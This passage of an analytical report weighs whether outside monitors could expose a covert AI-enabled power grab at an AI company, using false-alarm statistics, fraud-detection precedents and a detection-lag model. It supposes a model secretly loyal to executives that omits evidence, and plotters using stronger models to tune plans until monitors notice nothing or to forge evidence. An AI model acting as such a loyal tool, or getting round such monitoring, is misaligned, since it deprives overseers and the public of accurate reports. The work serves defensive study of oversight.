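Suppose an outside group tracks 20 indicators at each of five AI companies, and each indicator has a 5 percent chance of going off in any given month for innocent reasons. The group would get about 60 false alarms a year. It could instead wait until at least three indicators go off at the same company in the same month. If the indicators are independent, this happens by chance in 7.5 percent of company-months, or about four and a half times a year. Requiring at least five indicators would reduce false alarms to about one every six and a half years.

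But the stricter rule would also miss most plots. If a plot triples each indicator's chance of going off, to 15 percent, five or more go off in only 17 percent of months. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 66, which turns prior odds of 1 to 1,000 into a 6 percent probability of a plot. If the indicators share common causes, false alarms would be more frequent and each alarm would be weaker evidence of a plot.

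*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, a study of how people use automated warnings, explains that designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything critical. Most alarms then turn out to be false, so operators may react more slowly or not at all. But *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers heeded warnings about equally often despite different rates of false alarms.

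Unlike a driver warned of a hazard, who soon finds out whether it was there, a journalist or regulator warned of a power grab may never find out whether the warning was right. And since no such plot has come to light, a monitoring group has no past success to point to.

Careful wording may help a monitoring group keep people's confidence after a false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a study of volcano warnings, reports that people lose confidence most when they take alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. It suggests presenting alerts as signs of elevated risk, as fire-danger ratings do. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), a paper on catching forbidden uses of AI in academic writing, recommends that a report state the prior, the evidence used, the evidence missing and the resulting probability. A monitoring group could write that it puts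 the chance of a plot at 0.5 percent, assuming prior odds of 1 to 1,000, and that it has no data on the company's electricity use. Such a statement would get little press coverage, but the group could still defend it if the company turned out to be innocent.

### How statistics exposed backdated stock options

In one well-documented case, outsiders used public numbers to find widespread secret misconduct, the backdating of stock options. A stock option gives an executive the right to buy the company's stock later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. A company that backdates an option chooses the grant date afterwards, so it can pick a day when the stock was low and make the option more valuable. In public data, the stock then appears to fall before the official grant date and rise after it.

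The economist David Yermack documented part of this pattern in 1997. After 620 stock option grants to chief executives between 1992 and 1994, their companies' stocks beat the market by an average of more than 2 percent over 50 trading days. Yermack inferred that companies were making grants shortly before good news.

Erik Lie, a finance professor at the University of Iowa, proposed backdating instead. For *On the timing of CEO stock option awards* (2004), he collected 5,977 grants from 1992 to 2002. Stocks did 3 percent worse than expected in the 30 trading days before the 1,668 grants he could classify as unscheduled, and almost 4 percent better in the 30 trading days after. The part of each return that came from market-wide movements showed the same dip and rise. An executive may know that good news about the company is coming, but is unlikely to know what the entire market will do next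 week. Lie concluded that companies had chosen at least some of the dates in hindsight.

A rule change that took effect on August 29, 2002 allowed a sharper test. Executives now had to report grants to the SEC, the financial regulator, within two business days, when previously they could sometimes wait more than a year. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, found that the abnormal returns just before and after grants had been five to six times as large under the old rule. For grants reported within a day, the pattern disappeared. If companies had only been timing grants to precede good news, how quickly the grants were reported should have made no difference.

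In *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, Heron and Lie (2009) also estimated how common the practice was. They reasoned that if companies choose dates honestly, returns after a grant should be higher than returns before it about as often as they are lower. In a simplified example, 615 of 1,000 grants have higher returns afterwards and 385 have lower ones. If the honest grants split evenly, 385 fall on each side, and the remaining 230, or 23 percent of the total, are manipulated. Their actual estimate for unscheduled grants at the market price was also 23 percent before the new rule, and 10 percent after it. Lie reported these results to the US Senate in *Testimony of Erik Lie* (2006), adding that 29 percent of companies had manipulated at least one grant.

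The example doesn't show which 230 grants are manipulated. Each of the 615 has a 37 percent chance of being one of them, because the pattern is only twice as likely with manipulation as without it. Lie acknowledged in 2004 that his test might be useless for identifying particular companies.

Sometimes one company's record was striking by itself. In March 2006, The Wall Street Journal reported that all six stock option grants to Jeffrey Rich, the chief executive of Affiliated Computer Services, had come just before a rise in the stock. It put the odds of this by chance at around one in 300 billion. The economists Comolli, Jovanovic and colleagues criticized such calculations, pointing out that a company might grant options when it believes its stock is undervalued, or as a bonus for reaching a target that it then announces. The newspaper's figure assumes the grant dates were random. A likelihood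 ratio needs the probability of the pattern under all innocent explanations, which could be much higher.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probe Into Stock Options May Widen* credited Heron and Lie's research with setting off the federal investigations. The SEC's chairman described a more gradual process in Cox (2006), *Testimony Concerning Options Backdating*. The agency had worked with academics for several years and needed a fair amount of detective work to turn the clues into leads. A tip may also have helped, according to a Forbes article that Heron and Lie cite. By September 2006, nine years after Yermack's paper and about fourteen years after the earliest grants in Lie's data, the SEC was investigating more than 100 companies.

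Lie and Heron had thousands of similar grants on standard forms, a market price for every day, and a rule change that let them distinguish between two explanations. Analysts of AI companies have nothing comparable, because there are only a handful of leading companies and a covert power grab might happen only once. Investigators could also still punish backdating years later, while a power grab might be exposed too late to stop it.

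### Why the warnings about Madoff failed

Bernard Madoff claimed to earn steady profits by trading stocks and options, but he was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays investors with other investors' money. The Washington Times (2009) reports that Harry Markopolos, a Boston financial analyst, told Congress it had taken him four hours to work this out. Markopolos first wrote to the SEC in May 2000.

The version he sent in March 2001, now among the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001), compares three explanations: Madoff was extremely talented or lucky, the returns were real but came from something other than the advertised strategy, or the fund was a Ponzi scheme. Madoff reported only 3 losing months out of 87, while the market had 26. Markopolos then checked whether the strategy was even possible. It required selling call options, which give the buyer the right to purchase at a set price, worth as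 much as the fund's stocks. On May 2, 2000, all the outstanding calls on the relevant stock index in Chicago were worth:

102,745 contracts × $100 × 776.75 ≈ $8.0 billion

Markopolos estimated that Madoff managed $3 billion to $7 billion with the strategy, which would have required between 38 and 88 percent of the market. Other traders would have noticed such a large seller. Markopolos admitted that he had no hard evidence of fraud and asked only that the SEC visit Madoff.

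In October 2005 he sent another version, which listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely." The scheme ended when Madoff confessed in December 2008, more than eight and a half years after the first submission.

In Kotz (2009), *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, the SEC's inspector general explained what went wrong in the agency's handling of Madoff. Between 1992 and 2008, the SEC received six substantive complaints and conducted two investigations and three examinations, but it never verified Madoff's trading with an independent party. In 1992, staff wanted records from the depository that tracks who holds which shares, but got them from Madoff instead. Later, a financial institution that Madoff said he used to clear trades told the SEC that his account showed no activity for the period in question. A market regulator also told the SEC that he had no options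 positions on a certain date. Nobody at the SEC followed up on either answer.

The SEC's examinations also did harm. Madoff told hesitant investors that the agency had looked at his business, which reassured some of them. Meanwhile, several private firms with no power to demand documents had seen the same warning signs and decided not to invest.

In some respects, Markopolos had an easier task than an analyst of AI companies would. Madoff had to keep describing his strategy and returns to attract money, and anyone could compare them with the size of the options market. A group inside an AI company doesn't have to tell anyone what its diverted chips are doing. Markopolos also used a marketing document and conversations with Madoff's investors, so his evidence was not entirely public. And regulators had seen Ponzi schemes before but still dismissed an expert's explanation of this one, so they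 could easily dismiss a warning about a kind of crime that nobody has ever seen.

### False statements that outsiders can check

Companies that backdated stock options gave the wrong dates for their grants, and Madoff reported trades that never happened. Both made specific false statements that conflicted with records they didn't control, such as stock prices and options data.

A contradiction between a company's statement and a measurement can have a much higher likelihood ratio than an unusual quantity. If an AI company's compute costs jump, it may have paid high prices, won customers or started a large experiment, and an honest company could say so. If it says something that a measurement shows to be false, the remaining innocent explanations are mistakes, misunderstandings and other kinds of secrets. Suppose half of all plots would lead to a false statement about who uses the company's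 strongest model, but only 1 in 200 companies without a plot would make one. Such a statement would then have a likelihood ratio of 100.

| Hypothetical statement | Contradicting evidence | Innocent explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A data center is not yet in use | Thermal images show its cooling running for weeks | Testing before the opening |
| The company has no model much better than its public one | It publishes a result that the public model cannot reproduce | Far more computing time, or expert help |
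| A government tester examined the strongest model | The tester denies it | Confusion over versions |
| The company does not rent chips from a certain supplier | The supplier's prospectus lists the contract | A contract signed after the statement |

The closest real example at an AI company comes from Memphis, where thermal images contradicted the mayor's claim about how many of xAI's gas turbines were running. *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, dates the flight that took the images to April 24, 2025, about two weeks after the photographs the mayor was responding to. The center has a stake in the story because it represents opponents of xAI in court. Still, critics could hardly have settled the matter so quickly by arguing about how much power a data center ought to need.

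The contradiction was good evidence that officials had given the public a wrong number, but it was almost no evidence of a power grab, because a company that wanted to avoid a dispute over pollution would also have reason to understate its turbine count. The likelihood ratio depends on what the false statement is about and whether the company had a more ordinary reason to make it.

False statements are also easier to pursue. Someone can ask the company to correct or explain a specific sentence, and a deliberate falsehood in a financial filing or a report to regulators may be illegal, whereas an unusually large electricity bill is not. But a careful plotter would say as little as possible, and a refusal to comment doesn't contradict any evidence. Rules that require companies to make precise, regular statements would help even if some of the statements were false, because outsiders could check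 them.

### Suspicion and ordinary competition

Monitors may start to see plots in ordinary competition. AI companies hide their plans from rivals, hold back models, hire in secret and buy as many chips as they can. Anyone paid to look for a covert power grab will find something suspicious every week, and competitors or political opponents could use the accusations. The backdating investigations drew a similar complaint. In a 2006 law firm note, *New study from Professor Lie on option backdating*, Posner wrote that some people might call the scrutiny a "witch hunt." Even Cox told the Senate not to expect charges in every case.

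The objection is convincing against public accusations. At odds of 27 to 1,000, they would falsely target about 37 honest companies for every plot exposed, or 333 if the signals were fully correlated. The objection is less convincing against limited inquiries. Markopolos, who was right, asked only for a visit, and an honest company could answer a letter with three precise questions with perhaps a few days of work. An audit is a greater burden and should require stronger evidence, but far less than a conviction would.

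Setting these thresholds takes judgment as well as mathematics. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, governments negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1963 disagreed over the number of inspections. The numbers they proposed were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and did not come from seismologists. Somebody would similarly have to decide how many honest AI companies it is acceptable to bother for each plot caught.

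An audit also has to be good enough to change the odds of a plot. Suppose that an honest company always passes. If the audit would catch 90 percent of plots, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.1, so 27 to 1,000 becomes 2.7 to 1,000. If it would catch only 10 percent, a pass multiplies them by 0.9, which leaves them at about 24 to 1,000. The SEC's examinations of Madoff were weak, but investors treated them as strong evidence that he was honest. An auditor who only asks an AI company's executives what their chips are doing could give the public the same false comfort. A better audit would check their answers against records they don't control, such as the logs of the cloud companies that rent them the chips.

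## How far AI speeds up open-source analysis

An analyst can check an AI company's statements against records the company doesn't control, but has to find them first. Local governments, suppliers and image vendors each hold some of these records, and nobody has time to read them all. AI systems can read far more of them than people can. But they can also produce convincing fakes, and the strongest systems belong to the companies that outsiders would be investigating.

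### Which steps AI makes faster

An open-source investigation usually involves six kinds of work, and AI helps with some much more than others.

| Step | What AI can do | What still takes people or time |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Find databases, download and translate documents | Records requests, flights, new satellite images |
| Searching | Read every filing, flag likely buildings | Checking the candidates |
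| Measuring | Count visible equipment, run the calculations | Recognizing unfamiliar equipment |
| Linking | Match names, addresses and dates | Ruling out coincidence |
| Corroborating | Point out contradictions between sources | Getting evidence the company couldn't alter |
| Publishing | Draft a report and list its sources | Answering for it, persuading officials |

Epoch AI already uses AI for its map of data centers. When its researchers know roughly where a site is but can't find it in published satellite images, they use AI tools to look for text about it, which often turns up a more precise address, for example in a permit. They also use AI tools to find and search local permit databases, and language models to find company documents. An impact report from Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site, was helpful because it included information on the site's power capacity and number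 of chips. The researchers still do some searching and inspection by hand.

AI might also have helped with corroboration. A language model given the whole Omaha permit and Epoch AI's caption could have flagged that they gave different numbers of cooling towers. But a system that confused two kinds of cooling equipment, as Epoch AI did in Wisconsin, could repeat the error at every similar site before anyone noticed.

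Waiting is much harder to shorten than reading. Suppose an investigation takes 20 weeks, of which 12 go to reading and searching and 8 to waiting for records, flights and replies. If AI makes the reading ten times faster, the total becomes:

12 ÷ 10 + 8 = 9.2 weeks

Making the reading a hundred times faster would save only about one more week. A language model could not have provided the license or the better weather that the Floodlight reporter needed to fly a drone over xAI's turbines.

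### Linking records about the same project

Analysts already combine many kinds of records about data centers. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) identifies sites using an "LLM corpus" that draws on company filings, sustainability reports, energy databases, satellite images and policy documents.

Unfamiliar company names make open-source analysis harder. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that there is no public list of planned American data centers, and that developers often operate under holding companies for as long as they can. Meta, for example, used the name Wildcat LLC. Cleanview still found more than 500 projects, so an obscure name can delay discovery without preventing it.

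An informal proposal called "AML for AI" would go further. Banks use anti-money-laundering (AML) checks to connect transactions that look harmless separately. The proposal would similarly connect ownership records, customs data, building permits, electricity use, job postings, water use and satellite images to find companies that repeatedly appear together. Its author calls the idea very raw and took the list of possible data sources from one of OpenAI's GPT models.

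Such a system would have to deal with a great many coincidences. Among 10,000 companies there are:

10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 50 million pairs

If only 1 in 100,000 unrelated pairs shares an address or a lawyer by chance, the system would produce about 500 false links. Requiring a second shared detail would remove many of them, but unrelated companies that use the same lawyer may well share a mailing address too.

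US intelligence agencies tried automated linking well before today's chatbots. In a 2019 operation called Sable Spear, the contractor Rhombus Power used AI to analyze unclassified data on the illegal Chinese trade in fentanyl, a deadly opioid. Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, reports that the operation found twice as many companies and five times as many people in illegal or suspicious trade as human-only analysis had. The AI made its connections mostly from internet and dark-web data, and also wrote summaries of the evidence for possible criminal cases.

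These numbers are impressive, but they are counts of suspects, and Bajak doesn't report how many turned out to be guilty. Drug sellers also leave offers and contact details online because they need strangers to find them. A few executives using their own company's chips would have no reason to post anything similar.

Investigators also have to show where each conclusion came from. In 2024, thousands of US intelligence analysts were using Osiris, a CIA system that summarizes open-source material and annotates the summaries. The agency's technology chief, Nand Mulchandani, compared generative AI to a "crazy, drunk friend" and said analysts had to be able to mark the source of information with absolute certainty. AI models have improved a lot since then, but a court or regulator would still want to see the original documents, such as permits.

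### Searching a whole country for data centers

Software that detects data centers in satellite images could help find sites that no document mentions. Joshua Clymer's image classifier, published in 2025, is the basis for the 10 MW detection threshold. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones, which Koopmanschap and Barten list with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

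Since the classifier missed everything below 10 MW, the sample can't have included any sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true threshold could lie anywhere in that range. The result also doesn't show that the classifier would find every large site in a country. For example, if it recognized all 30 sites in a test, it could still miss up to about 10 percent of such sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't report the classifier's false-positive rate, which is the share of other buildings it wrongly labels as data centers. The classifier's usefulness for a national search depends largely on that rate. In a country with 5 million commercial buildings, including 500 large data centers, software that found all 500 could also flag many times that number by mistake.

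| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are data centers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 91% |

Even the second row might be good enough. At two minutes per alarm, one full-time analyst would need about 183 hours, or between four and five weeks, to check all 5,500. At a rate of 1 in 100, the work would take most of a year, and many of the images would be out of date by then.

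Software for finding other kinds of buildings gives some idea of what to expect. In an older project for UNICEF, the mapping company Development Seed searched Niger for schools. Its model detected about 79 percent of the known schools and flagged about 4,900 places in all, of which about 1,800 had very distinct school features. Some of the other 3,100 may have been schools that looked like ordinary buildings. A classifier built to find coal and steel plants confused the two and mistook rock formations for steel plants.

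*Global Renewables Watch* (2025) used AI to map commercial solar installations and onshore wind turbines worldwide in images from the second quarter of 2024, and dated their construction as far back as October 2017. The researchers trained their models on examples from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map, and added a simple model to filter out false positives. They then compared the total capacity in each country with official estimates. This is a reasonable check on the totals, but missed sites and false ones can cancel out. Solar panels and wind turbines are also easier to recognize than data centers, because they look much the same everywhere and few other things look like them.

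Analysts may eventually no longer need a separate classifier for each kind of building. An article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, proposes a system that represents pictures and written reports as lists of numbers, so that an analyst could type a description and search the whole planet for matching places. Subtracting a place's earlier numbers from its later ones would reveal new construction.

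But even a perfect search would mostly turn up legitimate businesses. Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. Searching a smaller area around a few companies would probably make more sense. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, gives an example from counterintelligence. People drop paper cups on the street every day, and occasionally one contains a message from a spy. A security service can't investigate every cup, but it can investigate every cup that a known intelligence officer drops. Similarly, if analysts examined only 2,000 buildings with some connection to the leading AI companies, a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about two false alarms.

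### How people found China's new missile silos

In 2021 researchers found three fields of missile silos under construction in the deserts of northern China. People made these discoveries largely by looking at commercial and free satellite images, so the discoveries are a useful baseline for judging how much AI speeds up such work.

Decker Eveleth found the first field, near Yumen in Gansu province, by recognizing the distinctive shelters that builders had put over the silos (Lewis and Eveleth 2021, *Chinese ICBM Silos*). Analysts knew this kind of shelter from a Chinese missile training area, where parts of a silo had been visible outside it. The field had 120 silos under construction, spread over about 700 square miles. A high-resolution image covers only about 30 square miles, so covering the field would have taken at least 24 images, even if somebody had known where to look. But Planet's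 satellites photographed the region almost daily at 3 meters per pixel, which was just enough to recognize the shelters.

Anchorage Daily News (2021) reported the first Chinese missile silo field on June 30. According to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*, the other two fields became public within the next seven weeks.

| Silo field | Start of construction | Publication | Interval |
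|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | March 2020 | June 30, 2021 | 15–16 months |
| Hami | Start of March 2021 | July 26, 2021 | Almost 5 months |
| Hanggin Banner | By mid-May 2021 | August 12, 2021 | About 3 months |

The intervals shortened partly because researchers now knew what to look for. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* reports that Matt Korda spotted the second field when only 14 silos had shelters. In *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site*, Lee used free Sentinel-2 images of the third field and recognized a construction pattern like that of the earlier fields.

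The table overstates the improvement, because the vast majority of the work at Yumen took place after February 2021, about four months before the news. Lewis and Eveleth at first thought that construction began then, but they found earlier work when they looked more closely at older images. Software that compared each new image with the previous one might have flagged that earlier work in 2020, but someone would still have had to decide that a few disturbed patches of desert were important.

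Finding the silos also didn't show how many missiles China meant to put in them. Lewis leaned strongly toward there being more silos than missiles, to complicate American targeting, while Eveleth was neutral. An AI system looking at the same closed shelters could not have determined the number either.

Replaying this case would be a good test for AI. Testers could give a system the images in chronological order and record when it first reports the silos and how many false reports it makes along the way. They would have to rule out the model recalling Yumen from its training data, perhaps by using a different site that became public only after training ended. A similar test with company filings could measure how well AI agents link records and whether they invent connections.

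### Cheap false evidence

AI also makes it easier to mislead analysts. Convincing fake photographs, videos and documents used to be hard to make without an intelligence agency's help, as Mulligan points out, but widely available AI models can now produce them. In an afternoon, a forger could fake an aerial photograph of a data center, an invoice for its chips and an email from its builder.

The number of fakes matters as well as their quality. Suppose a monitoring group receives 100 genuine documents and 100 fakes a year, and its checks accept 90 percent of the genuine ones and 5 percent of the fakes. It accepts 90 genuine documents and 5 fakes. If AI raises the number of fakes to 10,000 and the checks remain as good, the group accepts 500 fakes along with the 90 genuine documents, so only about 15 percent of what it accepts is genuine.

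Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at the research organization RAND, expects the same problem in espionage. Mulligan's article appeared in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in March 2026 but does not represent an official view. Mulligan argues that AI will make high-quality technical collection cheap and widely available while flooding the world with disinformation. Human sources would then become more valuable, because an intelligence service can test a person's reliability over time and use that person to check what machines collect.

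The argument is persuasive for espionage in general but less useful against a covert power grab, because the group would have replaced many of the employees an intelligence service might otherwise recruit. Mulligan also points out that human sources can use AI to lie. For example, a fabricator could run a model at home, give it the names and structure of a real organization, and sell the plausible reports it produces.

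Open-source analysts can defend themselves more simply by getting evidence directly from its source. They can request a copy of a permit from the agency that issued it, and order a new satellite image from a second vendor. A forger would then have to deceive or break into several independent organizations, which is much harder than generating a picture. This works less well for evidence that only one person could have collected, such as footage from a single drone flight. A company could also dismiss genuine footage as AI-generated, and the public might believe it. The best response would be to publish the original files and fly again with witnesses.

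Checking where an image came from doesn't help against deception that uses real objects. Lewis and Eveleth cite an account of how China protected an older missile by digging shallow holes that looked like real silos. A company could likewise put empty cooling units beside a building or lease a warehouse it doesn't need, though such decoys cost money and require workers.

### When insiders have the better models

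Many analysts rent their AI from companies they may want to investigate. Anyone who uses a company's model to investigate that company sends it the questions and the evidence. The company may promise not to look at them, but executives who can override security controls might break that promise. They might also influence the model's answers. Anthropic's hidden limits in Fable 5 showed that a developer can weaken a model on one subject without telling users. A model secretly loyal to those executives might leave an important permit out of its summary.

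Insiders also get new models earlier. The public got a model of Mythos Preview's class about three and a half months after Anthropic's staff did. The best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four more months. If both gaps are typical, an analyst using a downloaded model is seven or eight months behind an insider, and further behind if the company has secretly sped up its research.

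A group could use its lead to test its plan against analysts' methods before acting. Epoch AI and most academic researchers publish their methods, so the group could have a strong model apply them to the plan, change whatever stood out, and repeat until nothing did. Analysts could keep some of their checks private, but others would then have less reason to trust the results.

These disadvantages matter more for some tasks than for others. A model several months old may read permits and match addresses nearly as well as the best one. Much of this work is limited more by access to evidence, since no model can read a meter record that the utility keeps private. The insiders' lead would probably matter most for deception, because they could use their stronger model to look for weaknesses in the outsiders' model.

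Open-weight models, which analysts can download and run on their own machines, solve part of the problem. The company under investigation cannot read the questions or change the answers there. Such a model could still have hidden flaws, but they would be unlikely to protect that particular company.

Another solution is to use models from competing developers. If each of two models overlooks 20 percent of the relevant records, and their errors are independent, both overlook the same record only 4 percent of the time:

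0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

The real figure would be higher, since developers train their models on much of the same text.

Rival companies could also watch for a power grab. They have models of similar strength, know what normal operations look like, and would gain from exposing a competitor. That gain is also the main reason to distrust them, as with OpenAI's memo about Anthropic's computing capacity. A rival's accusation would be most useful if it cited records that others could check.

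Governments have satellites, investigators and legal powers, but they buy much of their AI from the industry they would be watching. Microsoft was offering OpenAI's GPT-4 for top-secret American networks in May 2024, and Bajak reports that the White House was concerned about poisoned models in US agencies. The CIA used models from several suppliers in Osiris, partly because the best model kept changing. This would also make it harder for a single supplier to mislead analysts.

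Foreign governments depend less on American suppliers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that private Chinese firms were marketing AI intelligence tools, though US officials and experts disagreed about whether the tools posed a genuine threat. A foreign government might be eager to expose a plot inside an American AI company, but it would also have a motive to invent one. Americans would therefore have good reason to demand evidence they could check themselves.

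Bollinger and colleagues recommend an international network of monitors that is independent of the leading AI developers and works mainly with open sources. One model is the Loss of Control Observatory, which has used conversations that users shared publicly to document hundreds of incidents of worrying AI behavior. Bollinger and colleagues consider steady funding from outside the AI industry the most valuable structural step, and think philanthropists could pay for the network now. Monitors who depended on one AI company for money would have a reason to look harder at its competitors than at the company itself.

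## Whether exposure can come before the power grab succeeds

Even if outside analysts correctly identify a power grab, exposing it helps only if they do so before the group has finished turning its AI advantage into power. AI could speed up the work of both analysts and plotters, so the outcome depends on which parts of that work it speeds up and by how much.

### A race with invented numbers

The detection lag, from the first trace of a plot to its exposure, is roughly a sum:

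detection lag = waiting for data + imaging + analysis + corroboration + official response

Official response time here means the time officials take to examine the evidence and accept that it justifies action. Stopping the plot then takes more time.

Nobody knows these quantities for a covert power grab, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that a revealing document becomes public after 30 days, a usable satellite image takes another 15, and analysts need 60 days to work out what the two mean together. Independent confirmation takes 45 days, and officials take 30:

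30 + 15 + 60 + 45 + 30 = 180 days

If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, cutting it from 60 days to 6, the lag falls to 126 days. If AI also makes corroboration three times faster, the lag falls to 96 days. Speeding up the analysis alone, even to the point where it is instant, would still leave a lag of 120 days, because the other four steps take that long.

Now suppose that conversion takes 300 days without advanced AI and 100 days with it. Subtracting the lag from the conversion time gives the outsiders' margin:

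| How outsiders use AI | Detection lag | Margin if conversion takes 300 days | Margin if conversion takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 180 days | +120 | −80 |
| Analysis ten times faster | 126 days | +174 | −26 |
| Instant analysis | 120 days | +180 | −20 |
| Analysis ten times faster, corroboration three times faster | 96 days | +204 | +4 |

If neither side uses advanced AI, outsiders have their evidence 120 days before the group succeeds. If AI speeds up conversion and outsiders use it only for analysis, they have their evidence 26 days after the group succeeds. If corroboration were also faster, they would have it 4 days before, which leaves very little time to stop the group.

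Analysis takes 60 days of the 180-day lag, so faster analysis alone can shorten the lag by at most a third. Thomas Kwa of METR, an AI evaluation group, applies the same reasoning to programmers at AI companies. If half of their work isn't coding, and that half is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double their output.

The rule limits plotters too. If 80 of their 300 days go to waiting for deliveries, signatures or a political opening, and AI can't shorten those waits, then to finish in 100 days they would have to do the other 220 days of work in 20, which is an elevenfold speed-up.

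A day saved at any step helps equally, and some steps can be shortened without AI. A rule that made the first document public after 5 days instead of 30 would save 25 days, almost half as much as the tenfold speed-up in analysis would save. If the wait stayed at 30 days, analysts who already knew where to look could order satellite images during it, which would save 15 days.

The calculation assumes that the first trace appears on the day conversion begins. If a group runs diverted chips for 60 days before anything is visible, every margin in the table shrinks by 60 days. If the group first has to build a data center, outsiders can see the construction before conversion begins, and the margins grow.

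Real delays also vary, so outsiders have only a probability of being in time. Suppose the lag and the conversion time are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 40 and 30 days. The margin then has a standard deviation of 50 days. Outsiders have about a 30 percent chance of being in time if the average margin is −26 days, and about a 53 percent chance if it is +4 days. If they need another 30 days to stop the plot, the 53 percent chance falls to about 30 percent.

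METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) illustrates how long outsiders can take even when a company cooperates. Anthropic showed METR a private version of its August risk report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR published these conclusions on November 5, 113 days after July 15, and AP (2026) reported on its work at Anthropic the same day. A group that started a power grab on July 15 and needed 100 days would have finished almost two weeks before publication.

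### How fast conversion might be

The 100 days are the most doubtful number in the race. Forethought expects that AI from a single project could contribute more thinking to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. It bases this on how many copies a company could run and how fast they could work, with one copy doing a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. But a weapon also needs materials, machine tools and tests. If design takes 50 of 300 days, making it instant still leaves 250 days of other work. Forethought answers that AI will eventually do the physical work too, which adds an assumption about robots.

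The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the length of task would grow about threefold during a detection lag of 180 days:

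2^(5.9 months ÷ 3.6 months) ≈ 3.1

Conversion would not necessarily become three times faster, because METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, while a power grab depends on judgments about people that no computer can check in advance. In the same update, METR found that models were weaker on less clear-cut tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

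It is also unclear how much improvement each doubling of an AI's time horizon represents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress could therefore be speeding up even if the doubling time stays the same. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no existing scale has steps that always represent the same amount of improvement.

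Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gave the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability. Naam derived horizons of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data and 9 minutes from Google's, so the benchmark figure was 133 and 177 times as long. Critics have suggested that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Still, a plot would involve unfamiliar people and institutions, so performance on messy real work is probably a better guide than benchmarks to what AI could do in one.

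Evidence from inside the companies is also mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was speeding up, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thought the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the speedup was only 1.4 times.

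Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on November 29, described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements could be true, because AI can contribute a lot to a process without making the whole process much faster. A formal assessment is stronger evidence about speed than a remark in an interview.

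Forecasts for the next step differ as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. But Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable. He thinks the twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop AI labor from helping, but that compute could still become a bottleneck later. Even without an explosion, he expects fully automated research to make AI progress two to three times faster, a pace he says "we can't handle."

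If conversion sped up by the same factor, the result of the race could go either way. With analysis ten times faster, outsiders stay ahead as long as conversion speeds up by less than:

300 ÷ 126 ≈ 2.4

There is little reason to expect the conversion of an AI advantage into power to speed up by the same factor as AI progress, since none of these figures measures that conversion. A company's models could improve twice as fast while an army took just as long to approve a contract. A group that already had all the access it needed could also convert its advantage quickly without any further progress in AI.

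### Why the last stage can be very short

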